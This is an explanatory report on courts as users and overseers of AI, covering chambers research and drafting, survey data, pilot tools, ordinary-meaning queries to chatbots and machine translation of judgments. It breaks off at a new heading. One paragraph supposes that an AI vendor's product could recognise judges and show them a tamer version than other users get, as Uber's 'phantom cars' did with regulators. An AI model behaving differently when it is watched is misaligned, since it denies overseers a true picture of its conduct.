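# Courts as Users and Overseers of Artificial Intelligence

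## The two roles of courts and where AI enters each

Courts deal with artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Judges and their staff use it, mostly to find law, summarise long files, translate and draft. Courts also police how lawyers use it in their cases and decide lawsuits over harm caused by AI systems. Most of the recent change comes from generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound in answer to a request. In courts this nearly always means a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text so that it can continue a text plausibly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Before generative AI, some courts already used risk assessment tools, statistical programs that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date.

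Much of this happens out of public view in chambers, meaning the judge's office and staff, including the law clerks who research and draft for the judge. Outsiders see what the parties file and what the judge signs.

### One motion, from filing to appeal

Suppose a worker sues a former employer in a United States federal court, and the employer files a motion to dismiss, asking the judge to end the case because the complaint, even if all of it is true, describes no breach of law. Motions matter because fewer than 2 percent of federal civil cases go to trial, and judges decide motions in many of the others, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020). The center, which is the federal courts' research and education agency, published this edition two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it is a good guide to how courts worked before generative AI.

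The employer's lawyer files the motion with a brief, a written argument that cites earlier cases, and the worker's lawyer answers with another. AI first enters here, when lawyers and people who represent themselves use it to research and write. The court plays no part in this use. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a public database listed more than 1,800 court decisions worldwide about alleged or established hallucinations (false content that a model presents as fact).

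The papers then go to the judge, whose law clerk, often a lawyer on a one- or two-year term, looks up the cases the lawyers cite and searches for any they missed. The clerk usually searches Westlaw or Lexis, the big commercial legal databases. Both now include legal research AI, a language model linked to the database, so here the vendors brought AI into chambers. A clerk can also encounter AI unintentionally, because ordinary Google searches increasingly open with an AI overview. Some judges ban AI in their chambers, but Ho and Martin point out that nobody has settled what such a ban means for these searches.

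Next the clerk writes a memo for the judge. It gives each side's arguments, the legal standard, the facts with their sources, and usually a recommended ruling. The court's own management may supply the AI tool for this step. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, a product that can draft memos and orders with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Neighbouring Riverside County signed up the same month. Los Angeles's contract is worth about $314,000 and Riverside's $10,000, according to a CalMatters story that LAist carried as *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. In Riverside seven staff attorneys have access to the product and mainly use it for research memos. Staff attorneys do for state judges much of what law clerks do for federal ones.

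The judge reads the memo and may hold a hearing. Some judges use AI themselves during hearings. Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli of Florida told a bar conference in March 2026 that he had recently used an AI tool mid-hearing to research a question that had just come up (Bloomberg Law, *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say*, 2026).

The judge can then rule on the motion with a single word, "Granted" or "Denied", or ask the clerk for a draft order or a full opinion. *In Chambers* (2025), Georgetown Law's writing guide for clerks and interns, describes a common sequence in which the clerk prepares an outline, the judge comments on it and the clerk then writes a draft. Anyone involved can use a chatbot. Some judges tell the winning side's lawyer to write the order and show it to the other side for approval, so a judge can sign text that a lawyer produced with AI even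 if nobody in chambers used an AI tool.

Before a judge signs an opinion, the Federal Judicial Center recommends that a clerk who did not work on it check the citations, including whether each case supports the point it is cited for. In 2020 this check guarded against mistakes. Now it is also the last chance to catch an invented case before it enters the law, and chambers sometimes skip it. In October 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Xavier Neals in New Jersey, acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to draft orders containing factual errors. Both said that the drafts had not gone through the usual review, as Murph (2026) recounts in *Guardrails First*.

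The clerk of court, the official who keeps the court's records, files the signed order and notifies the lawyers. If the judge wants the opinion published, it also goes to the legal publishers. An invented quotation that gets this far can end up in the databases that law clerks later search.

If the worker loses, the worker can appeal. A panel of appeals judges, each with law clerks, reads a new set of briefs, and AI can be used again at every step. Judge Kevin Newsom, who sits on the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, has argued that language models might help judges work out the ordinary meaning of words in a law. But the appeals judges do not see the lower court's memo, because law clerks owe their judge complete confidentiality and appeals judges work from the briefs and the official record. An appeals court can notice that a ruling cites a nonexistent case, but it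 will not ordinarily learn how the citation got there.

### How a model can invent a case

A language model produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Training adjusts its estimates of which piece is likely to come next. To answer a question, the model calculates those likelihoods, picks a piece partly by chance, adds it to the text and repeats. The same request can therefore bring different answers on different days, which *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes as a particular problem for courts, where people expect consistency. This basic process doesn't look anything up. A legal citation has a fixed form (two party names, a volume, a series of reports, a page, a year), and a model trained on thousands of examples can fill in that form with likely names and numbers whether or not the case exists. Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor who wrote the "playground"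 article with Olivia Martin, called it a "mistaken assumption" to treat ChatGPT or Claude as a "lookup engine" for American English (quoted in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, 2026). Lawyers who treat a chatbot as a case database make the same mistake.

Legal research AI first searches a database of real cases and statutes for passages that seem relevant to the question, then gives them to the model to base its answer on. Ferrari and colleagues call such methods grounding. The reader can check the linked documents, and made-up cases should become rarer. But the search can return the wrong passage, the model can misstate the right one, and a later court may have overruled the case. Ho told The Verge that it is "unclear and undocumented" how these systems handle changing precedent. An evaluation that Ho co-wrote found that leading legal research products still hallucinated between 17 and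 33 percent of the time. Products improve quickly, so those figures may be out of date, but errors persist. In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked a Westlaw tool to compare several states' laws on open government meetings, and for Pennsylvania it analysed a law on municipal pension funding. This kind of error is harder to catch than a fake case, because a clerk who looks up the citation finds a real statute and has to read it to see the mistake.

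### Courts as users and as overseers

As users, courts choose AI, buy it and rely on it, often through different people. In American chambers, individual judges largely decide whether to use it. Some forbid it, but *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a random-sample survey, found that most of the 112 federal judges who responded use AI at least occasionally. Court administrators do most of the buying. New York's court system pays for AI products from Microsoft, GitHub and Trados Studio and lets employees use the free version of ChatGPT but not the paid one, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*. New Jersey's courts built an internal tool on a publicly available language model and keep it inside their own network, according to MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. The state court of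 Rio de Janeiro has developed a generative assistant called Assis. Elsewhere judges get no such help. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who trains other judges in AI, has called courts "woefully deficient" at vetting AI platforms for judges, as quoted in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*.

If a lawyer makes a mistake by relying on AI, a judge may catch it. But Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel pointed out in Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* that a judge's own mistake has legal force as soon as the order is signed. It then stands until someone notices and corrects it.

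As overseers, courts set rules for the use of AI in filings and evidence, and punish people who break them. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi punished four lawyers and cancelled a civil trial after both sides had cited fake cases generated by AI. Courts also rule on AI outside their own proceedings, in a growing number of lawsuits involving AI companies. Both tasks require some knowledge of how the technology behaves. For example, a judge may have to decide whether a party's use of AI tainted a piece of evidence, or how much one side must reveal about the searches its AI ran.

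Ho and Martin argue from this that the roles should be combined, because judges who never use the strongest models will be badly placed to question lawyers who use them every day. They want the courts to run a secure test environment with models from several companies. This is a good argument for letting judges experiment, but a much weaker one for using AI in live cases, where litigants bear the consequences of what a judge has yet to learn about the tool.

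### Who oversees the judges

Higher courts are the main check on judges, but they can reverse a ruling only if someone appeals, and they review the decision rather than the working habits behind it. Chief judges cannot make up for these limits because they have no authority over how their colleagues decide cases.

Judicial conduct bodies handle complaints about judges' behaviour, and a wrong ruling is not in itself misconduct. A complaint against a federal judge goes to the chief judge of the circuit (a regional group of courts), and a council of circuit and district judges can review the result. The states have judicial conduct commissions.

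Court administrations write policy, train people and control money. In the federal system, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent interim guidance on AI to the whole judiciary on July 31, 2025. The guidance describes its contents as general, non-technical "suggestions". State administrations can be stricter with staff than with judges. California's trial courts must adopt a policy before they use generative AI, and the state offers a model policy they may copy. The model policy covers court staff for any use of generative AI, but judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role, according to California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025). This exemption is deliberate, since an administrator who could dictate how a judge reaches a decision would threaten judicial independence.

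Brazil has gone further towards central control. Its National Council of Justice supervises every court and judge except the Supreme Court, though it does not decide cases. The council regulates judicial AI by level of risk and bans some uses, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's published *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of October 2026 describes how judges use AI and what safeguards apply.

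Legislatures have a less direct role. Congress funds the federal courts and writes the statutes that organise them. Individual members can also question judges, though they cannot change rulings. Judges Wingate and Neals gave their explanations in reply to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee.

### What the double role puts in question

Because courts both use and oversee AI, and judges are so loosely supervised, three questions need answers: whether AI sways judges, whether the parties can find out, and whether courts that use AI can judge its makers fairly.

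Judges have long started from other people's drafts, so the worry about influence is partly old. The Federal Judicial Center warns clerks not to skew their research towards the result they favour. What may be new is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. One Los Angeles judge, speaking anonymously, feared that courts would take the tool's tentative decision as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, concedes that his product may be biased but argues that it has an advantage over human beings because people can test a machine for bias. The argument has some force, but it would be stronger if the company had published its test results, which it had not done when CalMatters wrote about the pilot.

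Parties have difficulty learning whether AI had a part in their case because chambers ordinarily keep their work secret, and the new rules do little to change this. The Los Angeles and Riverside policies require disclosure only when generative AI wrote a document entirely, so the courts may not have to disclose AI use in a memo or ruling that a person has edited. Los Angeles said that it tests its AI tool only on motions that judges have already decided, though its contract allows tests on live cases. Neither court would tell CalMatters whether the plaintiffs knew about the testing.

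The question about the makers arises because they also appear in court as parties. Ho and Martin warn that if judges type their thoughts into a company's product, the company might learn how a judge is leaning and adjust its strategy in a case before that judge. It might also recognise judicial users and give them a tamer version than other users get, much as Uber once showed regulators a fake version of its app with "phantom cars" that never arrived. Both dangers are hypothetical so far, and contracts could guard against them by forbidding a company to keep prompts or to treat judges differently from other customers. A separate legal test governs recusal, which is whether using a company's product should ever disqualify a judge from that company's case.

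## How judges and their staff use AI for research and drafting

Law clerks owe their judge confidentiality, so most of what outsiders know about AI in American chambers comes from judges who volunteered to talk about it. To get a more representative picture, Jaitley and colleagues listed 1,738 active federal judges: district judges, who run trials; magistrate judges, who assist them and handle many preliminary matters; bankruptcy judges; and appeals judges. In December 2025 they emailed a short questionnaire to 502 of these judges, chosen at random in proportion to the size of each group, and 112 replied.

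### What federal judges report

Of the 112 judges who replied, 61.6 percent had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily. The most popular tool came from Westlaw, which clerks already used for much of their ordinary searching. Thomson Reuters makes both Westlaw and CoCounsel, an AI assistant for legal work.

| Tool | Have used it at work | Use it weekly or daily |
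|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI-Assisted or Deep Research | 38.4 | 13.4 |
| ChatGPT | 28.6 | 4.5 |
| CoCounsel | 20.6 | 8.1 |
| Copilot | 15.2 | 2.7 |
| Gemini | 15.2 | 2.7 |
| Protégé or Lexis+ AI | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Perplexity | 2.7 | 0 |
| Claude | 0.9 | 0 |
| Vincent AI | 0.9 | 0 |
| Harvey | 0 | 0 |
| Legora | 0 | 0 |

Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0 percent, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5 percent. Two judges (1.8 percent) used AI to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents, while 7.3 percent used it to draft letters, emails and articles. Two judges selected "make decisions", but the questionnaire did not define that phrase, so it could cover anything from adopting a chatbot's conclusion to settling a scheduling question.

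Staff probably use AI more than judges do. In the survey, 39.8 percent of judges said that other people in their chambers used it for legal research, and some judges wrote that they did not know. A third of judges permit AI in chambers, a fifth formally prohibit it and about a quarter have no official policy, but these categories are imprecise. One judge who formally prohibits AI lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for research, and one who permits and encourages AI forbids using it to generate the content of orders.

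The survey's reported margin of error, about nine percentage points, covers only random variation in which judges were sampled, not the effect of the 390 judges who never answered. Judges who strongly like or dislike AI have a reason to respond, while those who use it quietly have a reason not to. If none of the judges who didn't respond had ever used a listed tool, the true figure for the sample would be 14 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 91 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't show where between them the true figure lies. It also shows almost nothing about appeals courts, because only six appeals judges replied.

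Some of the survey answers conflict. When asked about particular tools, 38.4 percent of judges said they had never used any of them. When asked what they used AI for, 51 percent chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen judges reported using a listed tool but then denied using AI, including three who had reported weekly use. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges forgot or use AI too rarely to count it. Some may also not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI, since the survey didn't define the term. Judges can therefore sincerely but wrongly deny using AI, which is a problem for any rule that relies on them to report their own use.

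In October and November 2025, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that does research for state courts, and the Thomson Reuters Institute held hour-long interviews with thirteen state and federal judges in ten states. According to NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI*, all thirteen use generative AI, but the interviewers deliberately chose early adopters, so the figure doesn't show how common AI use is among judges. Even these judges use it mainly for low-risk chores, such as planning training events, brainstorming for speeches and transcribing meeting notes, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Some also use AI to summarise documents or think up questions for oral argument, and some use it to draft opinions, but only after they have decided the case themselves.

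Most American judges sit in state courts, where only a rougher figure is available. In a survey published by Thomson Reuters (2025), 17 percent of state, county and municipal court professionals said their court was using generative AI. In California, CalMatters found that roughly a dozen of the 51 trial courts that answered its records requests were using AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. All these figures are at least several months old, and some more than a year, so current use is probably higher.

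### Legal research

A clerk using legal research AI types a question in plain English, such as whether an employee who resigned under pressure can still sue for retaliation. The tool returns a few paragraphs with links to cases. The clerk should then open each case, read the relevant passage and check whether later courts have rejected it. Westlaw also offers an AI summary of later courts' criticism of a case, which one judge in the federal survey specifically praised.

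Judges mostly treat AI's answers as a starting point. One federal judge's chambers uses AI for background on subjects it knows little about, such as controlled substances or investigative techniques. Another judge suggests trying it when ordinary searches turn up nothing. Several of the NCSC's early adopters instead treat AI like an intern and ask it only questions whose general answer they already know. AI is most useful to judges on unfamiliar subjects, but those are also where they are least likely to notice its mistakes.

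AI tools can make gross mistakes in legal research. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake. The judge didn't know which tool the clerk had used, so it is unclear whether a general chatbot or a legal research product was at fault.

Several early adopters have given up on AI for legal research because checking the answers took as long as finding them would have. Whether AI saves time depends on the question. A clerk can confirm in minutes that a case exists and supports a point, even if finding it by hand would have taken hours. But this checking exposes only mistakes in what the tool returned. If the tool missed the most important case, the answer won't show it, and the clerk has to run an ordinary search as well. Keyword searches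 miss cases too, but gaps are easier to overlook in a confidently worded paragraph than in a list of search results.

Some judges also use AI to check citations, both their own and the lawyers'. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, that she and her clerks now use AI to look for invented cases before they send out an order. This is safer than using AI for research because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check, and a missed fake leaves the judge no worse off than before, as long as someone still reads the citations. AI could also help judges check lawyers' briefs. One federal judge with between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time admitted in the survey to being unlikely to spot a fake case unless the other side pointed it out.

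### Summarising a trial record

Judge Xavier Rodriguez, a co-author of the federal survey, published a detailed account of his own experiments in *Judging AI* (2025). He had presided over *La Union Del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, in which advocacy groups, voters and an election official challenged two dozen provisions of a 2021 Texas election law. There was no jury, so Rodriguez had to make the findings of fact himself. The record contained testimony from about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. The federal courts' electronic filing system could not search many of the scanned documents or limit a search to the documents he cared about.

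Rodriguez turned to Merlin, a company that sells document-search software to litigators. After the court's IT department vetted the company, his chambers uploaded about a thousand documents to a secure site, including the testimony, the admitted exhibits, the parties' briefs and his own earlier orders. The software turned scans into searchable text. It answered questions as legal research AI does, but it drew on the case record and linked to the pages it relied on.

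Rodriguez compared this with the work of his staff. By a common rule of thumb, an experienced lawyer or paralegal summarises about 25 pages of testimony an hour, so the transcript alone would take 200 hours. His clerks and interns took much longer than that. When he asked Merlin how curbside voting works in Texas, it answered within seconds and drew on several witnesses. An intern covered the same subject from one witness's testimony on one day.

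Rodriguez found the intern's summary more focused and said it would have been the better one to put in an opinion. The two texts support his view. The intern reported that curbside voting could take upwards of 45 minutes, which is relevant in a case about burdens on voters. Merlin's summary omitted the delay but included a paragraph on drive-through voting, which is a different practice. The comparison is imperfect because the intern and Merlin had different material, but it shows that a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit what a judge most needs to know. Rodriguez used Merlin's summary as a starting point for exploring the transcript, which its links made easy.

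Rodriguez then gave Merlin a harder task. After publishing his ruling on the free-speech claims, he asked it to write findings of fact and conclusions of law on one of them, which concerned a ban on certain paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots. Merlin used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since superseded, to produce 1,685 summaries of the uploaded material and then a 12-page answer based on them. Only two or three pages were relevant. The answer discussed other parts of the law and even parties who were no longer in the case. It applied the legal test that the plaintiffs wanted, which Rodriguez had also chosen, but he suspected that Merlin had done so because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs.

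For his second attempt, Rodriguez asked only for facts. He named the plaintiffs and defendants, listed five topics and requested citations to the testimony. He called the ten-page result impressive. It included specific, accurate examples, such as a Houston group that had cancelled candidate forums and a state official who could not say how close a canvasser must stand for an interaction to count as "in-person".

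The improvement came partly from the clearer request, but the request also included the conclusion. Rodriguez told the model to provide conclusions "showing how Section 7.04 has limited the plaintiff organizations' free speech". He didn't ask whether the section had limited it, or what evidence the state had offered to the contrary. This did no harm in his test, because he had already ruled, and he acknowledges that he had to build some judgments into the prompt. A judge who used the same prompt before ruling would get a well-sourced case for one side. A newer model might well have written a better first answer, but the question would still be one-sided whichever model answered it.

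AI summaries can also include invented details. A judge in the federal survey had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Such errors are easy to catch if each statement links to a page of the record and someone follows the links. Scott Schlegel, the Louisiana appeals judge, uses AI to summarise testimony with such links and advises colleagues to double-check everything, as they would a first-year clerk's work.

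### Drafting memos and orders

Rodriguez says he will not currently use generative AI to draft orders he files. The best-documented attempt to bring the technology closer to drafting such orders is in California, where courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing Learned Hand, a tool that runs on several companies' models.

In the Los Angeles pilot, which has a much larger contract than Riverside's, six judges and their research attorneys have the tool and mainly use it to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. These are provisional decisions that California judges may issue before hearing the lawyers argue. In the Riverside pilot, only staff attorneys have the tool, and they work on civil and probate (wills and estates) cases. The Riverside court's chief executive, Jason Galkin, told CalMatters that they do not use it for tentative rulings.

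According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), Learned Hand's software checks every sentence of a draft order against the sources it cites, and founder Shlomo Klapper says judges can follow the sources themselves. This is a sensible defence against fake cases but a weaker one against a draft that ignores the losing side's best argument or relies on a minor precedent, because every sentence in such a draft may have a good source.

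Whether a judge sees an AI draft before or after reaching a decision also matters. The early adopters who draft opinions with AI decide first, as Rodriguez did. But a tentative ruling drafted by software can reach a judge who has not yet formed a view. Clerks' memos have always done the same, and researchers have run experiments on whether advice from a machine sways judges differently.

It is hard to tell how well the tool performs. Learned Hand (2025) announced that the Michigan Supreme Court had signed a contract after a pilot in which users compared the tool's output with the court's own work on past cases. Los Angeles is also testing on motions that judges have already decided, so any tentative rulings from the pilot so far should be practice versions. No litigant can be harmed by a mistake in these tests, but matching the original ruling is imperfect evidence of quality, because that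 ruling may have been wrong and a draft can reach the same result for bad reasons. Los Angeles says that it judges the tool by the standards it applies to law clerks, including accurate research and sound analysis, and reviews it every quarter. It would not describe in detail its criteria for extending the tool to criminal and family cases.

So far both courts use the tool mainly in civil cases, but the Los Angeles contract includes a plan to test it in criminal, family and probate cases. In criminal cases, the plan covers requests to exclude evidence and requests by convicted people to reopen their cases. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, called both "incredibly important" and said he did not want to risk an AI error in a criminal case. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the court's technology committee, told CalMatters that until recently she had not known the tool could go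 beyond civil cases. She explained that judges do not take part in contract negotiations because of ethical limits.

The most contentious possible use involves petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. A judge who attended a luncheon in March 2026 said two senior colleagues had described how the tool could produce tentative decisions on these petitions. Klapper and the court's executive officer, David Slayton, denied any such plan. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract would allow this use but said it had not begun.

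Emails from Riverside show how cases can be chosen. Klapper proposed starting with a common civil motion and said they could "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes". He asked which motions caused the court "the most pain". The court named disputes over evidence-gathering and lawyers' fees, and for criminal cases it suggested those with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences. The amount of paper helps identify where software would save the most work, but it is a poor guide to where a mistake would do the least harm. Galkin has since said the court doesn't know whether it will expand the pilot.

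### Chatbots as evidence of ordinary meaning

Judges often have to decide what a word in a law or contract means to ordinary people, and they usually consult dictionaries. In two concurrences, which are separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the result, Judge Kevin Newsom argued for consulting language models as well.

The first came in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* in May 2024. A child was hurt on a ground-level trampoline that a landscaper had installed in a client's garden, and the landscaper's insurer refused to defend him in the resulting lawsuit. One question was whether this work counted as "landscaping" under the policy. Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful and asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word, then whether installing an in-ground trampoline fell within it. ChatGPT and Google's chatbot both answered that it could. The insurer won on a different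 ground, so these answers did not affect the outcome.

Newsom argued that models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, account for context and are cheap for anyone to consult. He also warned that models hallucinate, that they may underrepresent people who write little online, and that lawyers could shop around for the model or question that gives the answer they want. He proposed using models alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

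In September 2024 he returned to the subject in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and the court had to decide whether the cashier had been "physically restrained", which would mean a longer sentence. The phrase is harder to look up than a single word. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what it meant, ten times each. The thirty answers differed in wording and length but shared the core idea of limiting someone's movement by physical means such as force or a barrier. The variation reassured him, because people would also have phrased their answers differently. Earlier decisions of his court settled the case, so once again the models did not affect the outcome.

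The main objection is that questioning a model is not the same as surveying people about how they use words. In a survey, researchers choose a population, draw people from it and count each person's answer. Ten answers from one model come from the same set of learned probabilities and differ only by chance, and a company can make them more or less varied by changing a setting. Thirty answers from three models are therefore closer to a survey of three people than of thirty, and even those three are not independent, because the companies train on much of the same text. Repeating the question shows whether a model's answers are consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong about ordinary usage.

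It is also unclear whose usage the model reflects. AI companies do not publish a full list of what they train on, and the material can include court rulings and dictionaries, so a model may repeat a legal definition when the judge wants an everyday one. The companies then train their models further to give answers that users like. Corpus linguistics avoids both problems because researchers count how writers use a word in a known collection of texts, and anyone can look at the examples and repeat the count.

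A weaker form of Newsom's proposal is defensible. Dictionaries aren't surveys either, and judges can choose the one that suits them. Newsom also published his questions, so others can dispute them, which they can't do when a judge doesn't disclose a chatbot search. A model's answer can reasonably prompt a judge to consider a meaning that the dictionaries missed, but it shouldn't count as a measurement of what the public thinks.

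### Courts that build their own systems

A court that buys a finished product depends on the vendor's choices. The Superior Court of Québec tried to make more of those choices itself, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteer judges used nine "agents", single-purpose chatbots that the court had configured on Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the agents each covered one statute and were meant to reproduce the relevant articles word for word. The court turned off web browsing and instructed the agents to refuse to draft judgments, interpret legal texts or summarise long documents.

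The restrictions partly worked. On test questions that court staff wrote and graded themselves, the statute agents always quoted the expected article, but only 50 to 80 percent of their answers were complete. More than half of the 893 sessions were with a general writing assistant, and 71 percent of the judges who answered a survey midway through preferred to do research with a separate tool from Québec's legal information centre. The court also depended on its vendor. When the model underneath Copilot changed from GPT-4.0 to GPT-4.1, the agents behaved differently enough that staff had to retest all of them, which delayed the launch by several weeks. The court had no AI specialists of its own and could not hire any without the justice ministry's approval.

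Brazil has built systems on a much larger scale because its courts have so many cases. In 2023 they had about 83.8 million active proceedings, and each judge had to close more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings every working day. Ferrari and colleagues describe several court-built systems. Rio de Janeiro's Assis connects to the state court's case files, so a judge can ask for a summary or a draft decision. The labour courts have Chat-JT, which draws on rulings from every level of those courts. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters, uses Logos to prepare draft rulings, and the Supreme Court uses MARIA to draft the summaries that accompany its opinions. Isabela Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped write the national rules on judicial AI, so she has firsthand knowledge of the subject but is not a neutral observer.

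Those rules let judges use generative AI to help with drafts but forbid them to ask it how a case should come out. These uses are hard to separate because a draft ruling has to favour someone, so judges comply only if they tell the system the outcome before it starts to write. A judge with eight or nine rulings to finish in a day will be somewhat tempted to skip that step.

Brazil's older systems sort cases rather than write text. The Supreme Court's VICTOR, which dates from 2019, was trained to recognise 28 recurring constitutional themes in appeals and could answer "inconclusive", leaving the decision to a civil servant. Athos, at the Superior Court of Justice, groups appeals that raise the same legal question so that the court can settle them with one precedent. It contributed to 40 percent of the recurring questions that the court formally recognised in 2020 and 2021. Ferrari and colleagues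 also credit it with helping to keep more than 350,000 cases from reaching the court by mid-2021. That is harder to establish, because litigants drop or settle cases for many reasons and might have done so without Athos.

China's courts also face heavy caseloads, but they use AI to supervise judges as well as to help them. Since 2015 they have been introducing "same-type case" systems, which are meant partly to limit judges' discretion. A judge uploads a complaint or a hearing record, and the software finds similar past cases, calculates how other courts have ruled and can generate a draft judgment. In Hangzhou, a system called Xiao Zhi summarises disputes, evaluates evidence and drafts documents, and in one widely publicised case it helped take a dispute from start to finish in under 30 minutes. Shanghai's System 206 helps judges check evidence in criminal cases, but researchers have found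 that its benefits are uneven and that it is used mostly in simple, common cases. Ferrari and colleagues rely on secondary literature for China, and it remains unclear how many judgments AI shapes.

In 2024 China's Supreme People's Court introduced FaXin, a national legal model with a database of 320 million documents and other entries. According to research that Ferrari and colleagues cite, FaXin alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and the record counts towards the judge's performance review. An American judge can reject a suggestion from Westlaw's AI without anyone knowing, but a Chinese judge who disagrees with FaXin may have to explain why, which makes agreeing easier even when the recommendation is wrong. The resulting judgments can become training data for later versions of the model.

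## How courts use AI for translation and transcription

Research and drafting tools help judges only if they can read the file and know what the witnesses said. But many litigants do not speak the court's language, and in many courtrooms someone still has to write down every answer by hand. Courts therefore also use AI for four language tasks. Translators work on written text, so a second reader can check a translation before it is used. Interpreters work on speech, and people in the courtroom act on their words at once.

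| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Who can catch a mistake | What a mistake does to a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating judgments for the public | A signed ruling | A copy in another language | A bilingual lawyer or translator, before publication | The party misunderstands the ruling |
| Translating evidence and filings | Contracts, messages, statements, lower-court papers | A version in the court's language | A professional translator, or the other side | The judge decides on wrong facts |
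| Interpreting live speech | Questions and answers | Speech or captions in another language | Only someone present who knows both languages | The party answers the wrong question or misses a date |
| Transcribing hearings | Sound | A written record | People who were in the room | An appeals court reads words nobody said |

### Judgments for the public

India's Supreme Court writes its judgments mainly in English, which many litigants do not read. Its software, SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software), could translate them into 18 Indian languages by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), a government paper. The Court posts the translations on a free public portal, and committees of the Supreme Court and the High Courts oversee their quality.

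People check the AI translations, and the workload is large. In 2023 the Supreme Court's secretary general asked every High Court to give top priority to translating 36,000 judgments and to finish by 26 November. The Delhi District Courts (2023) circulated a call for judges and practising lawyers, preferably with at least three years at the bar, to vet the translations for a fee. These reviewers aren't trained translators, but they understand legal terms, which the software is prone to get wrong.

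Justice K. V. Viswanathan of the Supreme Court found one such error in an AI translation of his first judgment there, as he recounted in Bar and Bench's *'Leave granted' became 'Chutti swikriti'* (2026). The judgment opened with "leave granted", which was translated into Hindi as approval of a holiday. In the Supreme Court, the phrase means that the judges have accepted a petition and turned it into a full appeal. They can dismiss a petition at the outset without giving reasons, but they must decide a full appeal in a reasoned judgment. The Hindi reader therefore missed the one phrase that explained what kind of decision this was. A Hindi speaker would notice this mistake because it is funny, but the ordinary Hindi word for "permission" would have looked fine and might still have left the litigant wondering what the Court had permitted.

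The Delhi High Court prints a notice on the Hindi versions of its rulings. Bar and Bench reports that litigants may use these versions only to understand the ruling, and that the English text governs for all official purposes. A bad translation therefore can't change what the court ordered, but it can still lead someone to pay the wrong sum or miss the deadline for an appeal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union relies on professionals throughout. It works across the EU's 24 official languages, and in 2025 its translation department received 1,404,825 pages and delivered 1,385,796, according to the Court's *Annual management report 2025* (2026). At the end of the year, 313,926 pages were waiting, about twelve weeks' work at that pace. The Court estimates that the year's load would have exceeded two million pages without the measures it has taken since 2004 to reduce translation, such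 as limiting the length of some documents and publishing many rulings only in part.

The Court's translators are lawyer-linguists, who have legal and language expertise. As the Court explains in *Efficiency-enhancing measures*, they work in an editor that shows the original and the translation side by side, sentence by sentence. For some sentences, a shared EU database offers wording that a person has already approved. For others, the lawyer-linguist can request a suggestion from the European Commission's eTranslation or the commercial system DeepL Pro. Both are neural machine translation systems, which learn from large collections of sentences paired with their translations. The lawyer-linguist then checks the suggestion against the original.

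This is the most careful arrangement described here, but the Court is still working out how to measure how much the software contributes to the result. It began looking for objective ways to assess the quality of neural machine translations in 2025, after using them for several years. The Court reports that overall quality remains very high, but this is its own assessment of text that people have already corrected. In 2025 it also gave all its staff an AI tool for translation and drafting, with guidelines on its use. A staff member who translates a document with this tool may be the only person who looks at the output. Wright (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Legal Translation at the Court of Justice*, argues that the right role for AI depends on what the translation is for. That seems correct, because a judge who wants to know roughly what a document is about needs a less precise translation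 than the national courts that will apply a published judgment.

### Evidence, filings and measured accuracy

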